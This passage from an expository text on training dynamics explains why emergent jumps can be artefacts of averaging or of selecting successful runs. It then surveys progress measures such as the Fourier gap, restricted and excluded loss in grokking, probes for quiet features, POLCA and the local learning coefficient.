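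Training on one task at a time gives more direct evidence, because the data contain no mixture of tasks to average. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separately on ten tasks, such as binary addition and graph search. On six of them, the best loss achievable with a given amount of compute barely improved over a wide range of compute, then fell rapidly.

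### Two clusters of runs

Averaging over runs is more misleading when some of them never succeed. Most plots of emergent abilities have one run per model size, so readers can't tell whether another seed would have given a different result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, with 200 seeds at each size, to add numbers and write the digits of the sum in reverse order. They trained the models on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy on the 40-digit sums and one with low accuracy.

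As the models became wider or deeper, the share of successful runs (those above 20% accuracy) mostly grew gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common result jumped when the high-accuracy cluster of runs became larger than the low-accuracy one. The invented figures below show how this happens if successful runs score 90% and failed runs 0%.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average accuracy | Most common result |
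|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 22.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 45% | 40.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 65% | 58.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 85% | 76.5% | 90% |

Someone who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of getting a plot with a single clean jump. The jump is most often between sizes 3 and 4, but only 22% of all plots have it there. In another 41% of plots accuracy goes up and down, and in the remaining 2% it is flat. Using the same seed number at every size does not help, because the starting weights of a small model have no meaningful relation to those of a larger one. On a counting task, Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that results jumped with model size for one seed number and rose almost linearly for another.

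In the addition experiment, highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or a width of two attention heads. Zhao, Qin and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a plot with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high.

Exact match could have created the clusters, so the researchers also scored each answer by the largest loss on any one of its tokens, and averaged this over the test sums. They chose the largest loss because errors are rare, and an average over all the tokens would hide them. This score has no cutoff: it changes continuously as the losses on the tokens change. The clusters remained, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a continuous score will smooth out every jump. (A continuous score can still be steep, and the worst token in a long answer may react strongly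 to a small change in the model.)

An experiment with MMLU avoids that worry by using the ordinary loss. Zhao, Qin and colleagues took a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds. When a tenth of the data was MMLU, some runs scored near 0% and others 25% or more. The runs' losses on MMLU were also clustered, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (*p* < 0.001), but their losses on the training data had one peak. With 1.5 billion weights and the same mixture, the runs consistently scored around 25% or better.

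The runs near 0% had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so these clusters mostly show whether a model can give a valid answer, not how much knowledge it has. Resetting the last layers of one pretrained model is also a limited substitute for pretraining it 80 times.

A grammar task shows how different sets of runs can have the same average accuracy. The training questions fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the test questions distinguished between them. Three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, so the typical run applied neither rule consistently. Among six-layer models, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, so an average of 70% would not describe any of them.

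Average accuracy can fall when fewer runs succeed, even if the successful runs are improving. On the counting task, average accuracy first dropped and then recovered as the models became wider. The drop came from a smaller share of successful runs, since the runs above 50% accuracy kept improving on average. The declines before a jump that Wei described in language models might have a similar cause, but testing this would require many runs at each size.

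Some of the failed runs may also have generalised with more training. The addition runs stopped after at most 30,000 steps, and one of Manir and Rupa's seeds generalised long after the others. A count of failures therefore means little unless we know how long the runs were.

### Looking at single questions and runs

The first step is to plot each question separately, preferably using the probability of the right answer, because accuracy on a single question jumps even when the network learns gradually. If there are too many questions to inspect, one can show them as rows of a heat map, sorted by when their probability passes 0.5. Steps appear as a sharp edge and gradual learning as a blur. Grouping questions by sub-skill also helps. POLCA finds groups from training dynamics, so nobody has to name the sub-skills first.

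Each run should also have its own curve. Runs can be averaged without blurring the jump if they are aligned so that step 0 is the moment of the jump in each one. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, demonstrated this with 50 simulated learners whose accuracy jumped from about 50% to nearly 100% at different times. The ordinary average rose gradually, but the jump reappeared when they aligned the learners on the start of a long stretch above 83%. In data from people learning to sort images by a rule, the aligned average went from 56% before the jump to 97% after it.

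Alignment can also make gradual learning look like a sudden step. Harris aligned each rat's data on the trial where an algorithm found the most abrupt change, and the average response rate showed a sharp step. He then simulated rats that learned gradually but whose responses varied randomly from trial to trial, and the same alignment produced an almost identical step. The algorithm tends to select moments when a random low is followed by a random high, so aligning on them averages the lows together and the highs together.

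Smith and Ell checked for a similar bias by simulating learners with known abilities, and found that it was negligible in their data. The same check works for networks if we generate gradual curves with realistic noise, align them, and measure the step that appears. Finding the jump with half of the test questions and plotting the average on the other half removes the bias from the choice of questions, but not the bias from fluctuations of the whole network, which affect both halves.

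When comparing model sizes, plotting every run as a dot or drawing a histogram for each size can reveal clusters of runs that an average would hide. Five seeds are rarely enough to see a small cluster. If 10% of runs belong to it, five seeds will miss it 59% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one such run requires 29 seeds.

Every average should come with the number of failed runs, the definition of success and the length of the runs. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* found that the height of the group curve was roughly the share of bees that ever responded multiplied by how consistently those bees responded. Similarly, a final average of 60% could mean that every run is right 60% of the time, or that 60% of the runs are always right and the rest are always wrong. A success rate based on few runs also needs an interval. With three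 successes in five runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 23% to 88%.

### How selecting successful runs distorts timing and order

Aligned plots leave out failed runs, because a run that never jumps has no moment to align on. The runs that remain are faster than typical runs. Suppose a network has the same small chance of jumping at every step, and the average waiting time is 100,000 steps. If all runs stop at step 100,000, about 37% of them will not have jumped, and those that have will have taken only about 42,000 steps on average. In this simple case, adding up the steps every run took before it jumped or was stopped, then dividing by the number of runs that jumped, gives the right average. When the chance of jumping changes over time, the median is a better summary, provided that at least half of the runs jump and the failed ones are treated as taking longer than the cutoff.

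Analyzing only the runs that finish before the cutoff can also make stages seem to compensate for each other. A run with a slow first stage may need a fast second stage to finish in time. Among successful runs, slow first stages will therefore tend to go with fast second ones, even if the two durations are unrelated across all runs.

Looking only at successful runs can also change the apparent order of the stages. Imagine 100 runs, half of which learn sub-skill A first and half B first. All the A-first runs learn the whole task, but 45 of the B-first runs get stuck. Of the 55 successful runs, 50 learned A first, so A looks like a prerequisite for B, even though half of all the runs learned B without A. The failed runs show something more useful, that learning B first makes it harder to finish. The distortion matters most when few runs succeed, as in one version of Alchemy, where roughly 7%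 of runs completed the third stage.

Choosing the best of many runs makes a jump look both earlier and steeper. If a single run has a 0.1%, 1% and 10% chance of success at three successive amounts of compute, the best of 100 runs has a chance of about 10%, 63% and nearly 100%. Naidu and colleagues trained between 1,316 and 3,565 models per task and reported the lowest validation loss for each amount of compute. This method suits estimates of the best achievable performance but reveals little about when a typical run would improve. Their plots of individual runs use the smallest amount of compute at which a model reached 100% accuracy, so these runs probably also learned unusually fast. To draw conclusions about the usual timing or order of stages, researchers need to include every run started under the same settings and follow the failed ones up to the point where they stopped.

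## Measuring progress inside the network during a plateau

On some tasks, a network's outputs hardly improve until it has nearly finished learning. Scoring the answers then cannot show progress, even if each run and question is scored separately. Researchers have to measure the network's weights, gradients or activations (the numbers it computes internally on the way to an answer). The idea of such a progress measure comes from two studies of small artificial tasks, one on parity and one on modular addition.

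### A task without partial credit

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), who introduced the notion in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parity. The input is a row of random bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a few of them, which the network has to identify. With five bits of which the first two are relevant, the answer to (+1, −1, −1, +1, +1) is −1. A rule that multiplies the first and third bits is right exactly half the time, the same as one that multiplies the fourth and fifth, so finding only one of the two relevant bits does not improve accuracy. With 50 bits and three relevant ones, there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and all but one give 50% accuracy.

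Networks learn this task anyway. Barak and colleagues tested 15 network designs on inputs of up to 30 bits, of which up to four were relevant, and used new random examples at every step. For at least one step size, each design reached 100% accuracy in at least 5 of 25 runs. Nearly all of them went through a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error.

Two findings suggest that training does not find the right set by random search. About 1% of random searches would finish within a hundredth of the average time, but Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start in a million training runs. The length of the plateau also depended mostly on the starting weights. Runs that shared them finished at similar times even when they trained on different examples, which would be odd if each run were an independent random search.

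### The Fourier gap

The gradient contains the information that accuracy lacks. It gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight increases, and training moves the weight the other way. Consider a single neuron that adds up the five bits, all with weight 1, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Let the loss be minus the product of this output and the right answer. The neuron cannot compute the parity on its own, whatever its weights, but its gradient already distinguishes the relevant bits from the others. For the weight on bit *x*ᵢ, the gradient is minus the average, over all 32 inputs, of

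(right answer) × *x*ᵢ × (1 if the total is positive, otherwise 0).

For the first bit, the right answer times *x*₁ is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₁, which equals *x*₂ because any bit times itself is 1. The total is positive for 16 of the 32 inputs, and *x*₂ is +1 in 11 of those and −1 in 5, so the average is 6/32, or 0.1875. For the third bit, the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ does not simplify, and it is +1 in 7 of the 16 inputs and −1 in 9, so the average is −2/32, or −0.0625. One step of training raises the weights on the two relevant bits by 0.1875 times the step size and lowers the other three by 0.0625 times the step size. If the step is small, none of the neuron's predictions change.

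Averages of this kind, of a function times a product of bits, are called Fourier coefficients. Let *S* be the set of relevant bits, *S*⁻ any set made by removing one bit from it, and *S*⁺ any set made by adding one. A function *f* with Fourier coefficients *f̂* has a Fourier gap of *γ* at *S* if, for all such sets,

|*f̂*(*S*⁻)| ≥ |*f̂*(*S*⁺)| + *γ*.

In the example, *f* is 1 when the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The two coefficients are 0.1875 and −0.0625, so the gap between their absolute values is 0.125.

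With *n* input bits, *k* of them relevant, the gap *γ* for this neuron shrinks as *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2), and the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/*γ*². With four relevant bits, increasing the number of input bits tenfold makes the gap about 32 times smaller, so detecting it takes about 1,000 times as many examples. In a small batch the gap is much smaller than the noise, so the advantage of the relevant bits has to build up over many steps.

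A steady advantage for the relevant weights can still produce a sudden fall in error. Barak and colleagues analyse an idealised network that divides the bits into *k* groups with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums. The gradient averaged over all inputs is nonzero only for the relevant weights, and each of these grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, the relevant weights share a value *w* that obeys d*w*/d*t* = *w*². It reaches 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99.

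Suppose each group has 100 bits. The 99 irrelevant ones, whose weights stay at 1, add up to random noise of about ±10. The relevant bit therefore has little influence on the sign of its group's sum until its weight is around 10, which takes about 90% of the training time. With four groups, reaching that weight takes about 99% of the training time. Barak and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49%.

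Their proof for ordinary two-layer networks is less complete because it requires special starting weights and batches so large that the right bits stand out after a single step. It therefore does not cover the long plateaus that occur with small batches. The evidence for hidden progress during those plateaus is experimental. Barak and colleagues computed the Fourier gap during training and found that it was large and tended to grow. They also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of the run. This measure rose gradually while loss and accuracy were flat, and it behaved differently in networks trained on noise.

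Computing the Fourier gap requires knowing the relevant bits in advance, which largely limits it to tasks that researchers have constructed. A gap near zero would mean that the current gradient hardly favours the right bits, but the network could still have learned something from earlier gradients. Weight movement can be measured without knowing the relevant bits, but it needs a comparison run with random answers because weights also move when there is nothing to learn. If weight movement stayed flat, no single weight would have moved far, although many small changes could still add up to something useful.

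In networks with 100 or 1,000 neurons and a polynomial activation, the error fell from the start, so the task itself does not make a plateau inevitable.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived their measures by reverse-engineering a one-layer transformer that they had trained to add numbers modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It grokked the task, and its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

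The finished network adds in roughly the way a clock does. A clock adds modulo 12, so turning the hand by nine hours and then by five leaves it pointing at two. The network represents a number *a* by the cosine and sine of an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number, the frequency. It then combines the two numbers with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

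Finally, for every candidate answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This amounts to turning the hand back by *c* and checking how close it is to zero. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and smaller for the others.

With a single frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. If *k* is 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the cosines. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, and an answer that is off by one would score about −2.

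Nanda and colleagues checked this description by removing parts of the network's computation. The loss of the intact network was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping only the waves at the five key frequencies in the output lowered the loss by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

### Restricted and excluded loss

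Applying the same removals to earlier checkpoints gives two progress measures. Both start from the logits, the scores a network gives to the candidate answers before it turns them into probabilities. For each candidate, the logits for all pairs of inputs *a* and *b* form a 113 by 113 grid, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves in *a* and *b*.

The restricted loss is the loss when only the constant and the 20 terms for the key frequencies are kept and the rest are set to zero. It shows how well the network would do with the rotation mechanism alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are deleted. Memorised answers should be spread over all the waves, so losing a few hardly affects them, but the rotation mechanism depends on the ones removed.

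| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the training and held-out losses are both flat. But the excluded loss rises, so the network increasingly depends on rotation even for pairs it had memorised. The held-out loss drops only during cleanup, when the network sheds the memorised solution. Until then, that solution presumably interferes with its answers to new pairs.

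The sum of squared weights falls in both of the later phases. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours the mechanism that needs less total weight. Grokking took longer with less weight decay and did not occur without weight decay or a similar constraint.

Both measures require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network, so researchers can use them to explain a jump afterwards but not to anticipate it. The researchers also had no way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes grokking as the controlled setting where progress measures have been demonstrated most completely, and even there the demonstration is retrospective.

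A high, flat restricted loss would mean that the final five frequencies alone do not yet give good answers. The network could still be forming the correct angles in its first layer, because both measures depend only on the logits. The excluded loss levels off during cleanup, while the held-out loss falls sharply, so a flat excluded loss does not mean that learning has stopped.

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* uses a measure called the Fourier fraction. Computing it requires knowing that the answer depends on *a* + *b*, but not knowing the frequencies or having the finished network. One averages each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum, and the Fourier fraction is the share of the total variation that these averages account for. It is 1 if every neuron responds only to the sum.

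In 20 runs on addition modulo 31, the researchers examined a stretch of 7,500 updates chosen in advance. The training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90% and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Even a theoretically optimal network of a related type reaches only 0.4, so the final value doesn't mean that learning was 12% complete. The fraction can also rise just because unrelated activity shrinks, and it could stay flat while the network gets better at using features it already has.

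### Partial solutions and repeated outputs

The Fourier gap and the restricted loss are each specific to one task. Gopalani and Hu looked for signs of progress that recur across several tasks. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and then writes the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. During the plateau, it already copies the first number correctly. The table shows what they found in this task and six others.

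| Task | Output during the plateau |
|---|---|
| Sums of neighbouring pairs | First number right |
| Running totals | First number right |
| Rearranging symbols | Right symbols in the wrong order |
| Adding numbers of up to four digits | Final carry right |
| Counting how often each symbol occurs | Almost entirely repetitions |
| Reversing or copying a sequence | Repetitions, during a very short plateau |

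Gopalani and Hu treat the repetitions in the counting task as a partial solution, although repeating a number doesn't obviously solve any part of the task. In the other cases, researchers can measure the partial solution only if they correctly guess which part of the task is easy. If the score for the part they chose stays flat, the network may be learning a different part.

Repetition is easier to measure. In the main task, the share of outputs equal to the next one rose to about 0.8 within the first 50 steps, then fell as the network improved. But this measure can miss repeated outputs that aren't next to each other. In the running-totals task, neighbouring correct answers are never equal, and the share of equal neighbouring outputs never rose much, even though the network was using only a few distinct numbers. Gopalani and Hu detected this repetition with entropy, which is low when a few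 symbols make up most of a sequence.

The hidden states, the vectors of activations at each position, also became alike. In the main task, the average cosine similarity between output positions rose to about 0.95 early in training, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. This average excludes the first position, where the network was already right. The high similarity fits the repetition, since the last layer received vectors pointing in nearly the same direction at these positions.

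Simple repetition seems easy to learn. When Gopalani and Hu trained a network just to repeat the first input number 16 times, its loss showed no noticeable plateau. That may be why networks start with repetition, but the researchers leave open why the hidden states become so similar.

Similar signs appear in language models very early in training. Gopalani and Hu had four Pythia models generate eight tokens for each of 100 science questions. The average similarity of the hidden states started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2, another open model, the average similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These two measures can be computed without knowing the task, but low and steady values later in training would not rule out a plateau on a particular ability.

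### Attention that improves before the loss

A transformer uses attention to bring information from other positions in the sequence to the position it is working on. To write the sum of the third and fourth numbers, it should attend to those two. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of total attention that went to the right positions. That share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run, and it was clearly rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely changed.

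They then intervened to test whether slow progress in attention was delaying learning. Multiplying the attention to the right positions by ten from the start made the network learn faster, and the similarity of its hidden states peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. The same change also helped when it began at step 25, 50 or 75. Multiplying the attention by 0.5 or 0.2 instead made the network take much longer to learn.

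In another experiment, researchers copied parts of a finished network into a new one, froze them, and trained the rest from scratch. When they copied the attention weights and the input representations those weights depend on, the new network had no significant plateau. A long plateau remained when they copied the feed-forward layer, or the input representations alone. This is good evidence that attention was the main bottleneck in this task, although it does not explain why the network learned the attention weights so slowly.

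The measure requires a list of the positions the network should attend to. In the main task, this list follows from the rules, but in other tasks it is less clear. The network trained on addition also attended somewhat to digits it had already written, and in the counting task only one of the two layers consistently showed a clear pattern. If the measure stays flat, attention is not moving towards the listed positions, but the network could still be getting the information in another way or learning to process what it already attends to.

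### Quiet features

A network may also compute an intermediate result, such as a carry, well before its answers improve. Naidu and colleagues looked for such results in six of their ten tasks: binary addition, binary multiplication, two graph search methods, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, and choosing activities that do not overlap. No model saw a training example twice, so these plateaus were not cases of grokking.

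The researchers used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. A probe for the carry takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability that the carry is 1. For each position and layer, they trained a separate probe on 10,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others. They also trained probes on a network with random weights, because the input determines the carry and even a random network passes on some information about its input. For each task, they probed one model size and only the best run at each amount of compute, so the evidence on features comes from a fraction of their runs.

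For the addition, multiplication and largest-sum tasks, the probes could read some intermediate results at the early positions before the loss fell sharply. For breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point, results at the later positions became readable first. Naidu and colleagues call results that become readable before the drop quiet features, and those that become readable during or after it loud features. The features did not always appear in the order of the standard algorithm's steps, and some appeared at the same time even though one depends on the other.

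To test whether a network uses a feature, the researchers removed it by ablation. If the probe computes *w*·*x* + *b* from the activations *x*, they replaced *x* with

*x*\* = *x* − (*w*·*x* + *b*)*w*/‖*w*‖².

This is the smallest change that makes the probe give both answers a probability of 0.5. For comparison, random directions were removed in the same way. The table shows some of the resulting losses.

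| Task | Feature removed | Intact network | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
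| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue of points to visit | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

In a network that does 16-bit addition, removing the carry direction multiplies the loss by about 40 million, while removing a random direction has almost no effect. Even so, the loss after removing the carry is only 0.031, which corresponds to a typical probability of 97% for each correct output symbol, or about 57% for a complete answer of 17 bits and an end marker. Guessing every bit would give a loss of 0.69, so the network can still do much of the addition.

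Removing the next bit of the first number from the activations had no effect at 16 bits. The network needs that bit for its next output, so it may have obtained it in another way. At 32 bits, removing the same feature made the network perform worse than guessing. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it in the form the probe reads.

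The addition networks had losses near 10⁻⁹ before the ablations, so they had evidently finished learning. The ablations therefore show that finished networks rely on the carry, but not that the carry found during the plateau caused the later drop. The probes give some reason to doubt that it did, because many quiet features became harder to read after the drop. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may have switched to other representations, but they did not investigate this. Intervening during training would test the causal link more directly.

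To use a probe, researchers have to choose an intermediate result in advance and know its correct value for every example. If the probe never does better than it does on a random network, training has not made the result easier to compute from a weighted sum of the activations. The network might still store the result in a more complicated form, or use a method that does not need it. Researchers who take the intermediate result from a textbook algorithm are guessing that the network follows that algorithm, just as they are guessing when they choose which digit to score.

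### Why plateaus occur

A general explanation for many plateaus is that training passes close to saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still decrease in some directions. Near a saddle point, the gradient is tiny, so the weights move slowly and the loss hardly changes.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) connects these points to the number of effective units in a network. A unit can be a neuron, an attention head or a convolutional kernel (a small filter that a network applies across its input). If two neurons have identical weights, they respond identically and training changes them identically, so they count as one effective unit. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a long time.

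The best solution for a narrow network also corresponds to points with zero gradient in a wider one, and these are usually saddles. In the simplest case, training first approaches the best solution with one effective unit and slows down. Then a second effective unit gradually grows, the loss falls, and the network approaches the best solution with two. Each plateau ends as another effective unit grows, so the network learns simpler solutions before more complex ones.

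In a two-layer linear network whose weights start at a small size *ε*, a component of the task with strength *s* initially grows roughly as *ε*·e^(*st*), reaching size 1 after time ln(1/*ε*)/*s*. With *ε* = 0.001, this takes about 6.9 units of time for a component of strength 1 and 13.8 for one of strength 0.5. Making the starting weights a thousand times smaller doubles both times. If two components are almost equally strong, they grow together and their stages can merge. In some other networks, including simple attention models, the stages separate mainly because one unit happens to start with larger weights than the rest.

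Zhang and colleagues prove for a broad class of architectures that these points of zero gradient exist and are connected by paths along which a wide network behaves like a narrow one. Their explanation of why training stays close to such paths is partly heuristic, and they work it out for two-layer networks with very small training steps. Because it concerns plateaus in the training loss, it does not directly explain the plateau in Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, which had already fitted its training pairs.

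The number of effective units could serve as a progress measure without knowledge of the right answers, but counting them requires a threshold for how large a unit must be. The count can stay flat while units grow below that threshold. For example, a unit that grows exponentially from 0.001 to 1 during the plateau is only at 0.03 halfway through, and a threshold of 0.1 would miss it for the first two-thirds of the plateau. On a logarithmic scale, its size would rise in a straight line throughout.

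## Searching for stages without naming them first

Measures such as the Fourier gap work only if researchers know in advance what the network should compute, and nobody could list everything a network has to learn to predict English text. For such tasks, researchers can search the training run for changes first and then work out what the network learned. Some methods group examples whose loss changes at the same time, and others look for turning points in a few numbers that summarise the whole network.

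### How POLCA groups examples

The simplest way to group examples is to record the loss on each one at every checkpoint and cluster the curves. But one example may depend on several skills, and its loss curve blends them just as an average over examples would. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) therefore also split each example's loss by the direction in which the weights move, using a method they call POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation).

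A network's weights define a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves this point, and each movement can be split into parts along perpendicular directions, as a walk can be split into a northward and an eastward part.

The first step of POLCA is to choose the directions. At regular intervals during training, the researchers find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding those already chosen. This direction is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Sharp curvature can also mean that the weights are swinging back and forth without making progress, so the researchers later discard any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole run.

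The next step divides each example's change in loss between neighbouring checkpoints among the directions. A direction's contribution is roughly

(slope of the example's loss along the direction) × (distance the weights moved along it),

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move 0.10 along one direction, where the slope is −2, and 0.15 along another, where the slope is +1. The contributions are −0.20 and +0.15. The loss on this example falls by only 0.05, so its ordinary curve looks almost flat although two larger changes are taking place.

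Adding up the contributions over time gives a curve for each example in each direction. The last step is to cluster these curves separately for each direction, so an example can belong to different groups in different directions.

Unlike the factors of accuracy, these contributions do not add up exactly to the total. They are approximations, and a few dozen directions cover only a small part of a space with millions of dimensions.

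### POLCA on arithmetic and English

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a task whose parts they knew. They trained a transformer with about 9 million weights to add two three-digit numbers, chose 50 directions over 10,000 steps, and followed 5,000 answer digits. For each direction, they dropped the digits whose loss rose along it, which on average was nearly half of them. They then checked the clusters against two known properties of each digit, its position in the answer and whether it received a carry.

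Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely recovered the digit positions but not the carries. In the best cluster, 51% of the digits received a carry, about what a random group would show, since roughly half of all digits above the units receive one. In the best POLCA cluster, 97% did, and that cluster contained about 74% of the carry digits that the algorithm had not set aside as outliers.

| Method | Carries in the best cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
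|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss curves | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

The comparison with ordinary loss curves favours POLCA somewhat, because 50 directions offer many more chances to find a good cluster than a single set of curves. The researchers also tuned the clustering settings on this task. But the split by individual weights had 50 chances too, and POLCA's second- and third-best clusters still had 95% and 90% carries. Surprisingly, random directions did nearly as well as POLCA. For finding carries, splitting the loss at all seems to matter more than the choice of directions.

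The choice of directions matters far more for the last column. That column counts clusters whose curves bend most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss has already levelled off. Every curve has a sharpest bend, even if it only wobbles, so this count does not establish that the late changes are abrupt. The printed formula also picks out the largest increase in slope, which in a falling loss curve marks the end of a drop, although the paper describes it as the start.

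For English, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a transformer with 40 million weights on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. They had no list of skills to compare with the clusters, so they labelled the clusters by grammar. A program tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three before it. If one or two tags at a given position covered at least 70% of a cluster, they gave the cluster a simple label, such as "one token after punctuation". They then read the ten examples nearest the cluster's centre and refined the label by hand.

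Of 30 directions, 26 reduced the average loss, and 22 of those had at least one cluster with a simple label. One cluster consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list. When the researchers clustered the ordinary loss curves, they found breakthroughs only very early in training.

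These labels are weaker evidence than the carries, because a person chose the final wording and nobody knows which skills the model has. The labelling also misses any skill that parts of speech cannot describe. Labelling random, same-sized groups of tokens would show how often a simple label appears by chance.

### The local learning coefficient

You can also measure how the loss responds to small changes in the weights instead of following examples. The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. It is low if the weights can vary a lot around their current values without increasing the loss much, and high if only a narrow range of weights keeps the loss low.

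To estimate it, researchers sample many sets of weights near the current ones, favouring those with low loss, and compute

LLC ≈ (*n* / ln *n*) × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the current weights),

where *n* is the number of training examples. A single weight *w* shows what the number means. If the loss is *w*² and the current weight is 0, the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, which is much flatter near 0, the LLC is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. The LLC is therefore also a measure of how complex the network is, and it can fall when the network stops relying on some of its weights.

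The Bayesian theory favours the region of weight space with the lowest value of roughly *n* × loss + LLC × ln *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.5 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.4 and an LLC of 30. The theory favours the simpler region below about 1,460 examples and the more accurate one above that, so a little extra data can cause an abrupt switch. Training by gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and how far the theory applies to it is an open question. The theory also defines the LLC at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one.

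Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used this idea to divide training runs into stages. They computed the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it briefly levelled off. They looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure that matched each stage only after setting these boundaries.

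Their language model was a transformer with two attention layers and about 3 million weights. The table combines their findings with the changes in loss and LLC reported in an earlier version of the work, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | To predict the next token from the current one alone |
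| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | To use word order and common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | To attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | To find and continue repeated sequences |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The researchers used a different test for each stage. For the first stage, they compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the data. The match was closest near the first boundary, when the model's loss against those frequencies was only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible. For the second stage, they deleted the model's information about token positions. This deletion began to harm the model's predictions only in that stage.

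The model developed a single mechanism over the third and fourth stages. An attention head in the first layer keeps track of which token came before each position. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, then finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie", for example, the model can predict "Curie" the next time it reads "Marie". As the induction heads formed, the model got better at using earlier text to make predictions, an ability called in-context learning. The heads had already begun to exchange information in the second stage, before any measurable change in what they attended to or in the model's outputs.

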